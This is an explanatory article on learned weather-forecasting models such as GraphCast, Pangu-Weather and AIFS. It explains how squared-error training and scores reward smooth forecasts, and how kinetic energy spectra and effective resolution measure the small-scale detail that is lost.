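# High benchmark skill without physical consistency in learned weather models

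## How learned weather models are built and scored

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the future state of the atmosphere from its present state. Between 2022 and 2026, these networks caught up with the numerical models that forecasting services have relied on since the 1950s, and surpassed them on most standard scores. But a forecast can score well and still contain errors that a meteorologist would notice, such as fields that are too smooth, winds that don't fit the pressure, or tropical cyclones that are too weak. These flaws matter to people who use the forecasts, and they bear on a broader question, also debated about language models, of whether high benchmark accuracy is evidence that a system understands its subject.

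### Numerical models and their starting state

A numerical weather model solves the equations of atmospheric motion and heat in successive time steps on a three-dimensional grid. The usual standard of comparison is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, has grid points about 9 km apart. Many cloud and radiation processes are too small for such a grid to resolve, so modellers approximate their effects with simplified formulas called parameterisations.

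The equations must start from a known state of the atmosphere, but instruments don't measure all of it. ECMWF fills the gaps with data assimilation, which combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result, called the analysis, is the starting state for the next forecast. An analysis is therefore partly model output, and where observations are sparse, most of it comes from the previous forecast.

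The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the analysis grow. ECMWF therefore also runs an ensemble, ENS, made up of one unaltered control forecast and 50 forecasts with slightly altered starting states and random changes to the parameterised physics. The spread among the members is an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty.

### Training on ERA5

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by running the version of its system in service in 2016 on observations from every year since 1940. ERA5 gives the hourly state of the atmosphere on a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km. Training usually starts with 1979 because satellite data before 1980 are very limited (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, 2023). ERA5 is more accurate for some quantities than for others. Its rainfall sometimes differs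 greatly from rain-gauge readings, as Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues caution in *WeatherBench 2* (2023), which presents their widely used benchmark for learned models. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns to imitate a numerical model's reconstruction of the atmosphere, including its errors.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical procedure. The network, built at Google DeepMind, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Each state consists of 227 numbers (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, at the surface and at 37 pressure levels) for each of about a million grid points. During training, the researchers took the two input states from ERA5, compared the output with the ERA5 state for the target time, and averaged the squared differences. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the network's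 36.7 million parameters to reduce that average. The researchers repeated this process with other dates between 1979 and 2017. Neither the network nor its training uses an equation of motion, so any realistic relation between wind and pressure in the output comes from the examples.

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast by running forty times in a row, feeding its latest output into the next run as part of the input. Modellers call this a rollout. Because an error at one step passes into the next, Lam and colleagues lengthened the rollout during training from one step to twelve and scored the whole three-day sequence. This lowered the error at long range but made the long-range fields blurrier.

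Bi, Xie and colleagues at Huawei (2022) built Pangu-Weather from four separate networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combined them so that each forecast uses as few steps as possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps, compared with 28 for a model that uses only six-hour steps. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while HRES takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

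### Single forecasts, ensembles and hybrids

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS Single each produce one forecast per starting state. AIFS Single was the first learned model that ECMWF put into daily service beside the IFS. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it began operating on 25 February 2025, and its developers trained it, like GraphCast, on mean squared error. In July 2025 ECMWF added AIFS ENS, a learned ensemble with 50 members and a control. ECMWF trained it on the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole forecast distribution.

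Both versions start from the IFS analysis, so they depend on the numerical system they compete with. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20% when they started the first version of AIFS from the analysis of the upgraded IFS, due in May 2026. Further training on samples of the new analysis restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

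A hybrid model keeps a numerical solver. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues present NeuralGCM, which keeps the equations for large-scale motion but replaces the parameterisations with a neural network that estimates the effect of clouds, radiation and rain in each vertical column of air. They trained the network while it was coupled to the solver, on forecasts of up to five days. ECMWF has tried a looser combination in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), which runs the complete IFS but relaxes its largest motions, roughly 2,000 km across and more, towards a learned forecast.

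### Scores and scorecards

Root mean square error (RMSE) condenses the differences between forecast and reference into one number. For a given variable, height and lead time (the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), the WeatherBench 2 definition is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}w(i)\,\bigl(f_{t,i,j}-o_{t,i,j}\bigr)^2}$$

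Here *f* is the forecast and *o* the reference, *t* runs over the forecasts, and *i* and *j* run over latitudes and longitudes. The weight *w(i)* is smaller near the poles, where a grid cell covers less ground. Errors are squared, so one error of four degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of one degree, which favours smooth forecasts over sharper ones.

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether departures from normal weather are in the right places. Let *f′* and *o′* be the forecast and the reference after subtraction of the climatology, the usual value for that place, date and hour. Then

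$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\sum_{i,j}w(i)\,f'_{t,i,j}\,o'_{t,i,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}w(i)\,f'^{\,2}_{t,i,j}\;\sum_{i,j}w(i)\,o'^{\,2}_{t,i,j}}}$$

An anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 1 means that the forecast and actual departures from climatology have the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. ECMWF's rule of thumb is that the forecast positions of weather systems are no longer useful when the ACC is below 0.6. The size of the departures hardly affects the ACC, which would stay the same if every forecast departure were halved.

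For ensembles the standard measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast distribution and *Y* is the value that occurred,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

A lower CRPS is better. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, and the second lowers the score for spread. Suppose a front is equally likely to arrive before or after noon, so the noon temperature will be either 8°C or 12°C. An ensemble split evenly between the two values scores 2 − 1 = 1 in either case. If every member gives 8°C, the score is 0 or 4, which averages 2. If every member gives 10°C, the score is always 2. In general, the expected CRPS is lowest when the forecast distribution equals the true one, as the even split does here. For a single forecast, the CRPS reduces to the mean absolute error. In practice, verifiers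 compute the CRPS for one variable at one place and time, and then average the results.

A scorecard shows many such averages side by side. Each cell covers one variable at one height and lead time, and its colour shows the percentage by which the model's error is below or above that of a baseline, often HRES. Forecasters pay special attention to the row for Z500, the geopotential at 500 hPa. Z500 is in effect the height at which the pressure has dropped to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up, and a map of it shows the large-scale pressure pattern.

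### From FourCastNet to WeatherNext 3

In February 2022, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues presented *FourCastNet*, a network with ERA5's full horizontal resolution. They reported that its RMSE and ACC were comparable to the IFS's up to three days ahead and slightly worse up to a week. In November, Bi and colleagues reported that Pangu-Weather outperformed the IFS on every variable they tested, from one hour to one week ahead. Its five-day RMSE for Z500 was 296.7 m²/s², compared with 333.7 m²/s² for the IFS. These correspond to errors of about 30 and 34 metres in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface.

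GraphCast followed in December. Lam and colleagues compared it with HRES on 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times each, 1,380 targets in all. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in the training objective. With the highest level (50 hPa) excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the remaining targets. The comparison excluded rainfall because of known biases in ERA5.

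These comparisons used ERA5 both to initialize the learned models and to score them, which is not possible for a real-time forecast. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF therefore ran Pangu-Weather from the same operational analysis as the IFS and checked both against later analyses. Over the Northern Hemisphere in the winter of 2022–23, Pangu-Weather matched the IFS in RMSE at lead times beyond three days. This result is more modest than outperforming the IFS on every variable, but it was obtained under operational conditions by the center that develops the IFS.

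By 2026, learned models beat physics-based models on most average scores. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most surface and upper-air variables out to 15 days, even though its grid spacing is 31 km against the IFS's 9 km. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's model of the same name with the second version of AIFS ENS over only six weeks, in July and August 2026, and reports that the Google model's errors were about 10% lower on average for upper-air variables in the first forecast week. WeatherNext 3 also trains directly on weather-station readings. For near-surface temperature at stations excluded from training, its CRPS in 2024 was up to 40% lower than that of ENS at short lead times.

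Not every comparison favors learned models. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found the uncorrected physics-based IFS ensemble substantially better than the uncorrected learned AIFS ensemble at every lead time they examined. Statistically correcting both narrowed the gap and left the IFS ahead mostly at short range. A learned model can lead on most variables and still trail in such a comparison, so a forecaster with a particular use in mind cannot choose a model from a global average alone.

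### Accuracy and physical consistency

A lower average error means that the forecast values, taken one variable and one place at a time, are on average closer to what happened. RMSE and CRPS, computed in this way, contain no term that links the wind at a point to the pressure around it, or one day's field to the next. A perfect forecast would get these links right, but forecasts five days ahead are far from perfect, and very different fields can have the same large error, including fields that could never occur.

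Physical consistency is how well a forecast agrees with known relations between variables, scales and times, as distinct from how accurate it is. Kochkov and colleagues report consistency and accuracy under separate headings. Their consistency checks include how energy is distributed over large and small motions, whether wind and pressure are in balance in the midlatitudes, and whether rainfall minus evaporation is realistic. Some violations are absolute, such as the negative rainfall that McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues mention in *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of models from eleven institutions. Most violations are matters of degree, and numerical models have them too because they only approximate the physical equations.

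The actual weather of 1 January 1995 would be a physically consistent but useless forecast for 1 January 2020. Conversely, the average of the ENS members had the lowest RMSE of all the forecasts that Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared, but they point out that it is not a plausible state of the atmosphere.

Sharpness and calibration are different properties. Meteorologists call a map sharp when it keeps fine detail, and a forecast distribution sharp when it is narrow. Fine detail can still be inconsistent with the pressure field. An ensemble is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so when it gives rain a 30% chance, it should rain about 30% of the time. A first test divides the spread of the ensemble by the RMSE of its mean, and the ratio should be close to 1. *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) uses the CRPS to assess the calibration and sharpness of the distribution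 together, but this score does not measure physical consistency. One baseline in WeatherBench 2 is an "ensemble" of thirty members, each the ERA5 weather for that date in one of the years from 1990 to 2019. Its probabilities are roughly right over the long run and each member is a realistic state, but the distribution is very wide and contains no information about the particular day.

Scores and physical consistency can also vary independently in models in daily use. In the second version of AIFS Single, Clare and colleagues obtained a realistic Hadley circulation, the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics, which the previous version had misrepresented. This did not directly improve the verification scores. WeatherNext 3 has the better scores, but Rasp and colleagues find hexagonal patterns in its individual ensemble members, most severely in rainfall and in the station forecasts.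 The patterns follow the mesh on which the network does its internal calculations.

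## Why average-error scores reward smooth forecasts

When the weather is uncertain, a forecast that averages the possible outcomes has a lower expected RMSE than one that shows a single outcome, even if both use the same information. This follows from the arithmetic of squared errors and holds for any forecaster. It affects learned weather models most because they are trained to reduce this kind of error.

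### The forecast with the least expected error

Let *Y* be tomorrow's temperature at some place, and let *μ* be its conditional mean: the average of the values it could take, weighted by their probability given what is known today. For any forecast *x*,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(x-Y)^2=(x-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The variance doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected squared error is lowest at *x* = *μ*. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median of *Y*. Raising *x* a little adds to the error if *Y* turns out lower than *x* and subtracts the same amount if *Y* turns out higher, so it reduces the expected error until *x* reaches the median, where the two cases are equally likely. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives both results in a general theory of how to score single-valued forecasts.

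RMSE is calculated from the squared error in each cell, so the map with the lowest expected score has the conditional mean in every cell, even if those values cannot occur together. Suppose a storm of depth 10 is equally likely to be in either of two cells, with depth 0 in the other. A sharp forecast that puts the storm in one cell has no error if it is right and a total squared error of 200 if it is wrong, for an expected value of 100. A forecast of 5 in each cell always has a total squared error of 50, even though two half-strength storms are not a possible outcome.

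Meteorologists call the score of 200 a double penalty, because the misplaced storm counts once where it was forecast and again where it occurred. A forecast of no storm scores only 100, which is better than the score for predicting the storm in the wrong cell.

Switching to absolute error doesn't reliably favor a forecast with a sharp storm. In the two-cell case, the sharp and smooth forecasts both score 10. If the storm is equally likely to be in any of ten cells, the median is 0 in every cell, so the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error has no storm anywhere.

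### The best amplitude for an uncertain pattern

Real forecasts are seldom a coin toss between two cells. More often a forecast pattern of highs and lows partly matches the true one. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how strong such a pattern should be. Let the true pattern have variance 1, and let the forecast have amplitude (standard deviation) *a* and correlation *r* with the truth. The expected squared error is

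$$a^2+1-2ar$$

which is lowest at *a* = *r*. A forecaster who wants the lowest RMSE should therefore shrink the pattern to a fraction *r* of its natural strength. Shrinking it from 1 to *r* reduces the squared error from 2(1 − *r*) to 1 − *r*², and reduces the pattern's energy, which goes with the square of the amplitude, to *r*².

| Correlation with the truth | Best amplitude | Energy kept | Fall in RMSE |
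|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 49% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 29% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a 13% lower RMSE costs 75% of the energy.

The same rule holds separately for each wavelength, because the total squared error is the sum of the errors at all wavelengths. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, so the forecast with the lowest squared error keeps the broad pressure pattern almost intact and removes much of the fine detail. Removing that detail also raises the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), although shrinking everything equally would leave it unchanged. If half the variance lies in a large pattern that the forecast gets exactly right and half lies in small features that it predicts no better than chance, the ACC is 0.5. Deleting the small features from the forecast raises it to 0.71.

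Subich and colleagues tested whether a network behaves this way by tracking a coarse version of GraphCast during training. After the first random outputs, the strength of temperature features about 400 km across, 1.5 km above sea level, stayed close to their correlation with the truth in the six-hour forecast. The network first smoothed these features away, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. The smoothing therefore didn't mean the network was unable to produce fine detail. When they continued GraphCast's training with a loss function that doesn't reward damping, its forecasts became sharp.

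### Why longer rollouts increase the smoothing

Training a network on single steps of three or six hours gives little reward for smoothing, because most features are still predictable after so short a time. Training on a three-day rollout adds the errors at 12 hours, 24 hours and so on up to 72. By then many more features are unpredictable, so *r* and the best amplitude are both lower.

The German weather service tested this on its own learned model (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *AICON*). It trained a version with 52 km grid spacing on single three-hour steps, then trained a copy further on rollouts of eight steps, or 24 hours. In forecasts for June 2025, the copy had a lower RMSE than the service's numerical model for most upper-air variables in the Northern Hemisphere and the tropics, but it had less energy than the original at scales below 1,000 km. The developers valued the detail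 more than the lower RMSE, so they left rollouts out of the 13 km version, which entered service in March 2026. That version is better than the numerical model for most surface variables in the first few days but worse for surface pressure after about day two. It still loses some fine detail, as expected, because some small features are unpredictable even three hours ahead.

In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, the German model kept the most energy of all the learned models over a broad range of scales, but its errors grew faster. The China Meteorological Administration's model, which was trained on forecasts out to day ten, had the lowest RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa beyond day seven, but its winds were too weak even in patterns 8,000 km across. These models differ in more than their training, so the contrast is only suggestive. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area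 modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, in which rollout training significantly reduced the same regional model's variability in every quantity tested.

Training on longer rollouts doesn't lower RMSE indefinitely. According to the *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), the added blur improved RMSE up to seven steps, and further steps blurred the forecasts more without a matching gain. Models also learn more than blur from rollouts. Lam and colleagues trained versions of GraphCast on rollouts of different lengths, then blurred each one's output by the amount that minimised its error. The versions trained on longer rollouts gained less from this because they had already learned to blur, but they still had lower RMSE at long range afterwards.

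### Is a learned model just an ensemble mean?

If the conditional mean has the lowest RMSE, one simple interpretation is that a learned model computes that mean. The mean of a good ensemble estimates the same quantity, so the model's forecasts should resemble it. Bonavita (2023) tested this in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* by comparing Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's ensemble mean, scale by scale, for temperature and wind speed at two heights.

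After 12 and 24 hours, the ensemble mean still had almost as much energy as ERA5 at every scale because its members had hardly diverged, but Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its energy at wavelengths below about 670 km. After five days, the positions of whole weather systems differed between ensemble members, so their mean was weak at those larger scales. Pangu-Weather kept its large systems closer to full strength. It was therefore too smooth at first and later too sharp for a conditional mean.

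The errors are consistent with this. Between days three and ten, Pangu-Weather had a slightly lower RMSE than the single IFS forecast but a clearly higher RMSE than the ensemble mean. A model that produced the conditional mean would have matched or beaten the ensemble mean.

Pangu-Weather's training probably accounts for much of the mismatch. Its developers minimised absolute error, which favours forecasting the median, although the median equals the mean when the distribution is symmetric. More importantly, none of its four networks forecasts more than 24 hours ahead, so training never penalised a sharp but misplaced storm on day five. The early smoothing is consistent with the damping rule, which uses the model's own correlation with the truth. Under that rule, a network that can't yet predict a 400 km feature should damp it, even if a numerical model can predict it well.

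Other learned models give different results. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that the Chinese model trained out to day ten does resemble an ensemble mean in its errors and energy. By contrast, *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) repeated Bonavita's comparison with an ensemble of learned forecasts and found that each member's energy stayed constant throughout the forecast, somewhat below ERA5's. Only the average of the members lost energy. How closely a learned model resembles the ensemble mean thus depends on how it was trained.

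### Whether smoothing is a mistake

A defender of the smooth forecast can reply that it is the right forecast to give under that score. Gneiting makes the best argument for this view. He simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price. The first knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true conditional mean. The second always forecast 5 and the third always 0.05. The first won easily on squared error, but the third narrowly won on absolute error and the second won on relative error. Gneiting concludes that a comparison means little unless the forecasters know in advance either the score or the specific quantity they should forecast, such as the mean.

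By that standard, a network trained on squared error and ranked by RMSE has done its job well. Comparing it with HRES is less fair. HRES computes one possible course of the weather, and its developers did not design it to produce a conditional mean, which is the forecast RMSE rewards.

A smooth forecast suits users who care about what the score measures, such as someone whose losses grow with the square of the temperature error at one town. It doesn't help a forecaster who must warn of storms deeper than 8. In the two-cell example, the smooth map shows a depth of 5 everywhere, so it would never trigger a warning, although each cell has a 50% chance of a storm of depth 10. The mean is correct, but it doesn't give the probability of a storm or show what the storm would look like. A good ensemble can provide all three, which is one reason developers now train models on the CRPS.

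### How much of the skill smoothing explains

Smoothing alone can, in principle, lower RMSE substantially. In a calibrated ensemble, members differ from the truth as much as they differ from one another. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) explains that the expected squared error is then 2*σ*² for one member and (1 + 1/*M*)*σ*² for the mean of *M* members, where *σ*² is the forecast variance. Averaging 50 members therefore lowers RMSE by 29% without adding any knowledge of the weather. In the paper's nine-member ensembles, the measured gain at day five was close to the formula's prediction. GraphCast's RMSE for Z500 was only about 7 to 14% below that of HRES, so the size of its lead doesn't rule out smoothing as the whole cause.

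Lam and colleagues therefore gave HRES the same advantage. Using forecasts from 2017, they fitted a filter for each variable, height and lead time that weakened each wavelength by the amount that minimised the squared error. They then applied such filters to both models' forecasts for 2018. Filtering generally narrowed the gap between the models but rarely changed their ranking. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, compared with 90.3% before filtering.

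This is good evidence that GraphCast's lead doesn't come only from blurring, but the test somewhat favors GraphCast because the filters blur the whole globe equally. They can't smooth an uncertain storm track while leaving a predictable mountain wind sharp, as an ensemble mean does and a network can learn to do. Lam and colleagues didn't compare GraphCast with the ensemble mean, which scored better than Pangu-Weather.

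Another source of skill is the correction of systematic errors. If a numerical model is always a degree too warm over some plateau, a network trained on past analyses can learn to avoid that error, which blurring would not remove. GraphCast's local biases, averaged over the globe, were smaller than those of HRES for most variables up to about six days ahead, and generally larger after that. Bonavita thought it reasonable to expect such corrections but left open how much of the models' skill they account for.

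Sharp forecasts are a more direct test, because smoothing can't explain their good scores. A single member of the learned ensemble *FourCastNet 3* (2025) is much sharper than the output of earlier learned models, but still has a lower RMSE than a single member of the IFS ensemble. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) pulled the largest motions in each member of the numerical IFS ensemble towards a learned forecast. Forecasts stayed skilful for up to two days longer in the tropics and about half a day longer elsewhere. The amplitude of the winds fell by only 1 to 2% at most scales, which by the damping rule would lower RMSE by about 1%, while the CRPS for tropical wind and temperature aloft improved by up to 25%. The gain was much smaller, typically 1 to 3%, for surface forecasts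 checked against weather stations. Even so, the learned model must have contained better information about the large-scale flow than the IFS did.

Hybrid models also give a rough idea of how much sharpness raises RMSE. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the hybrids' RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa was higher than that of the learned models that guided them, by a nearly constant 0.1 to 0.2 K. They attribute the difference to the small-scale weather that the numerical solver restores, some of it in the wrong place.

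## Kinetic energy spectra: how much small-scale motion a forecast keeps

A kinetic energy spectrum shows how much of the wind's energy is in motions of each horizontal size, and it is the standard way to measure smoothing. A forecast that has lost fine detail has too little energy at short wavelengths, even if its map of highs and lows looks normal.

### From a wind field to a spectrum

The calculation starts with the eastward wind *u* and northward wind *v* in every grid cell at one pressure level, such as 500 hPa. The kinetic energy per kilogram of air in each cell is (*u*² + *v*²)/2. The spectrum shows how this energy is distributed across motions of different sizes.

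The analyst first writes each wind component as a sum of fixed wave patterns on the sphere, called spherical harmonics, much as a sound recording can be written as a sum of sine waves. Two whole numbers label each pattern. The total wavenumber *k* sets its wavelength, which is about 40,000 km divided by *k*. The zonal wavenumber *m* runs from −*k* to *k*, and its absolute value is the number of waves around a circle of latitude. Patterns with the same *k* have the same scale but different orientations. When *m* = 0, the pattern is bands parallel to the equator, and when *m* = *k*, it looks like the segments of an orange.

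Each pattern has a coefficient, a complex number that gives the strength of the wave and its phase, which is the position of its crests. The analyst squares the strengths and adds up all the patterns that share a total wavenumber:

$$E(k)=\frac12\sum_{m=-k}^{k}\left(|\hat u_{k,m}|^2+|\hat v_{k,m}|^2\right)$$

Summing over *m* removes the orientation and leaves one energy value for each scale. With suitable units, these values add up to the average kinetic energy of the original map. Squaring removes the phases, so the spectrum does not show where the waves are.

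The grid limits how small a wavelength a spectrum can include. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares learned ensemble models on a common grid with 360 points around each circle of latitude, so its spectra stop at wavenumber 179, a wavelength of about 220 km.

### The slopes of the observed spectrum

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the atmosphere's spectrum is close to two straight lines. At the scale of ordinary high- and low-pressure systems, energy falls roughly as *k*⁻³. At shorter wavelengths, in the mesoscale, it falls more slowly, roughly as *k*⁻⁵ᐟ³. Halving the wavelength cuts the energy to an eighth in the steep range but only to about a third in the shallow one. Measurements from commercial aircraft established this pattern in the 1980s, and modellers often use it to check numerical models, as Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the differences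 in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra*.

The slope changes gradually, and studies place the change at different scales. *Convective and orographic origins of the mesoscale kinetic energy spectrum* (Kouhen, Storer and colleagues, 2024) puts the mesoscale between 10 and 400 km, while Li and colleagues start it at 1,000 km. The steep slope agrees with the theory of two-dimensional turbulence, but the cause of the shallow one is still in dispute. Kouhen and colleagues mapped the slope around the world and found that mountains and rainfall make it shallower. *Global sonde datasets do not support a mesoscale transition* (2025) disputes that the transition exists. A forecast with a −5/3 slope therefore agrees with the aircraft record, but no settled theory explains that slope.

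Small scales hold very little of the total energy. On a −3 slope, waves at wavenumber 100, which are about 400 km long, have a thousandth of the energy of waves at wavenumber 10. A model can therefore lose most of its motion at that scale with almost no change in its average wind energy.

### Effective resolution

Researchers measure how much detail a forecast keeps by dividing its kinetic energy spectrum by that of a reference such as ERA5. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which this ratio falls below a chosen threshold. At shorter wavelengths, the forecast's motions are too weak, even though the model still outputs values for every grid cell.

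Numerical models also have an effective resolution coarser than their grid, because they approximate gradients from a few neighbouring points, add artificial damping to stay stable, and estimate turbulence instead of calculating it. For the American model MPAS, Li and colleagues take the effective resolution to be eight times the grid spacing, or 240 km on a 30 km grid. Learned models don't have these limits, but training them on squared error has a similar effect.

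Bonavita published an early measurement of Pangu-Weather's spectra for temperature and wind speed at 850 and 250 hPa, using forecasts from October 2018 to March 2019. IFS forecasts stayed close to ERA5 up to about wavenumber 200 (200 km) and had more energy beyond it, as expected from their finer grid. Pangu-Weather began to lose energy between wavenumbers 60 and 80 (500 to 700 km). Its 0.25-degree grid could in principle represent waves as short as 56 km, about a tenth of those wavelengths.

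The loss of small-scale motion grew little after the first day, which Bonavita attributes to Pangu-Weather's separate 24-hour network. The loss was hard to see on ordinary maps of three-day forecasts, where Pangu-Weather's contours of surface pressure and wind were only slightly smoother than those of the IFS.

The journal version, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), adds GraphCast and FourCastNet. It concludes that none of the three models properly reproduces weather at the mesoscale or at the larger scales just below the size of ordinary highs and lows.

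Bonavita (2024), in *On the potential and limitations of ML forecast models*, also used the spectra to test how much of the learned models' skill comes from smoothing. Bonavita measured the ratio of each learned model's spectrum to the IFS spectrum at every lead time, weakened the IFS forecasts by the same ratio, and scored them again. The IFS scores improved little for geopotential and temperature. For wind and humidity, whose errors lie more at small scales, Bonavita attributes the learned models' skill largely to smoothing. Lam and colleagues reached a weaker conclusion for GraphCast, which kept its lead on most targets after a similar filtering. The two results are compatible if smoothing explains much of the margin for wind and humidity but seldom all of it.

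### Good scores with a missing slope

Li and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather can have high forecast skill and still produce the wrong kinetic energy spectrum. They started Pangu-Weather and two versions of MPAS from the same ERA5 state on 10 July 2021 and ran each for 11 days. Pangu-Weather had the lower RMSE for Z500 during the first eight days, and its anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) fell to 0.5 about 15 hours later than the 30 km MPAS's did. But Pangu-Weather didn't reproduce the spectrum's −5/3 slope, and it had too little energy at wavelengths below about 1,000 km. In the lower stratosphere, the shortfall began at about 2,000 km.

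They then split the wind into a rotational part, which circulates around highs and lows, and a divergent part, which flows together or apart as air rises or sinks. At 300 hPa and a wavelength of 400 km, Pangu-Weather had 56% of ERA5's rotational energy but only 25% of its divergent energy. The damping rule would produce such a difference, because divergent wind is harder to predict. At 100 hPa, in the lower stratosphere, both percentages were below 15%.

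This was a single forecast, and MPAS held sea surface temperature fixed, which may have reduced its accuracy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model is better in general. The loss of small-scale kinetic energy is better supported, since it agrees with Bonavita's results from another season.

### Results from PhysMetrics.Weather

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, present nine public tests of physical consistency. Three use spectra, and the others cover the conservation of mass and energy and the balance between variables. They applied the tests to ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020, made by HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, the hybrid NeuralGCM, and FuXi, another learned model. They kept each forecast on its own grid because interpolating to another grid smooths the field and would distort the result.

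A model's effective resolution here is the wavelength at which the kinetic energy of its 500 hPa wind falls below half of ERA5's and stays there for five consecutive wavenumbers. The table gives it in kilometres.

| Model | 12 hours | 120 hours | 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 111.5 | 111.5 | 111.5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
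| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

The constant values for HRES and NeuralGCM are the shortest wavelengths that the method can measure on their grids. HRES never fell below half of ERA5's energy within that range, so its true limit could be finer. NeuralGCM's grid is coarser, at 0.7 degrees, so at 12 hours Pangu-Weather still resolved slightly smaller motions. By day five, NeuralGCM resolved much smaller motions than Pangu-Weather. Its numerical solver may be one reason, and another may be that its developers trained it with a loss term that compares fine-scale spectra directly. Subich and colleagues point out that nobody has shown which of these features is necessary.

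Pangu-Weather changed little after day five, while GraphCast kept losing detail. Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*. They find that a perfectly trained single-forecast model approximately follows the mean of the forecast distribution, but only over the lead times in its training loss. That range was at most one day for Pangu-Weather and three days for GraphCast, so GraphCast's training encouraged more smoothing.

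Kasteleyn and colleagues also checked whether Pangu-Weather was more accurate on days when its forecasts were smoother. They found almost no relation, with differences in effective resolution accounting for less than 3% of the variation in RMSE for Z500 and for temperature at 850 hPa. They conclude that their tests measure something that RMSE does not. Their result compares one model's forecasts across days, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a smoother model can score better than a sharper one.

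### How the threshold changes the result

Published effective resolutions for the same model can differ widely. Pangu-Weather's is 500 to 700 km according to Bonavita, around 1,000 km according to Li and colleagues, and 269 to 505 km in the table above. The first two estimates use the scale at which the spectra visibly separate, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues, whose values are in the table, use the scale at which half the energy is lost. Effective resolution also depends on the variable and the height. At 850 hPa, for example, GraphCast's ten-day value is 817 km instead of 1,127 km.

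Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated their calculation with other thresholds. The next table gives the results at 240 hours, in kilometres. The 50% values differ slightly from those in their main results.

| Energy the forecast must keep | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 371 | 702 | 315 |
| 50% | 520 | 1,251 | 315 |
| 70% | 910 | 2,107 | 348 |
| 90% | 1,668 | 6,672 | 2,502 |

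At a 90% threshold, NeuralGCM looks worse than Pangu-Weather because a small shortfall at large scales counts as a failure. Kasteleyn and colleagues chose 50% partly to avoid such results, so the choice is reasonable but not neutral. Effective resolution is therefore most useful for comparing models measured by the same method, and the full spectrum is safer than any single number. Of the two purely learned models in the table, GraphCast is smoother at every threshold.

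### Why too much small-scale energy is also a fault

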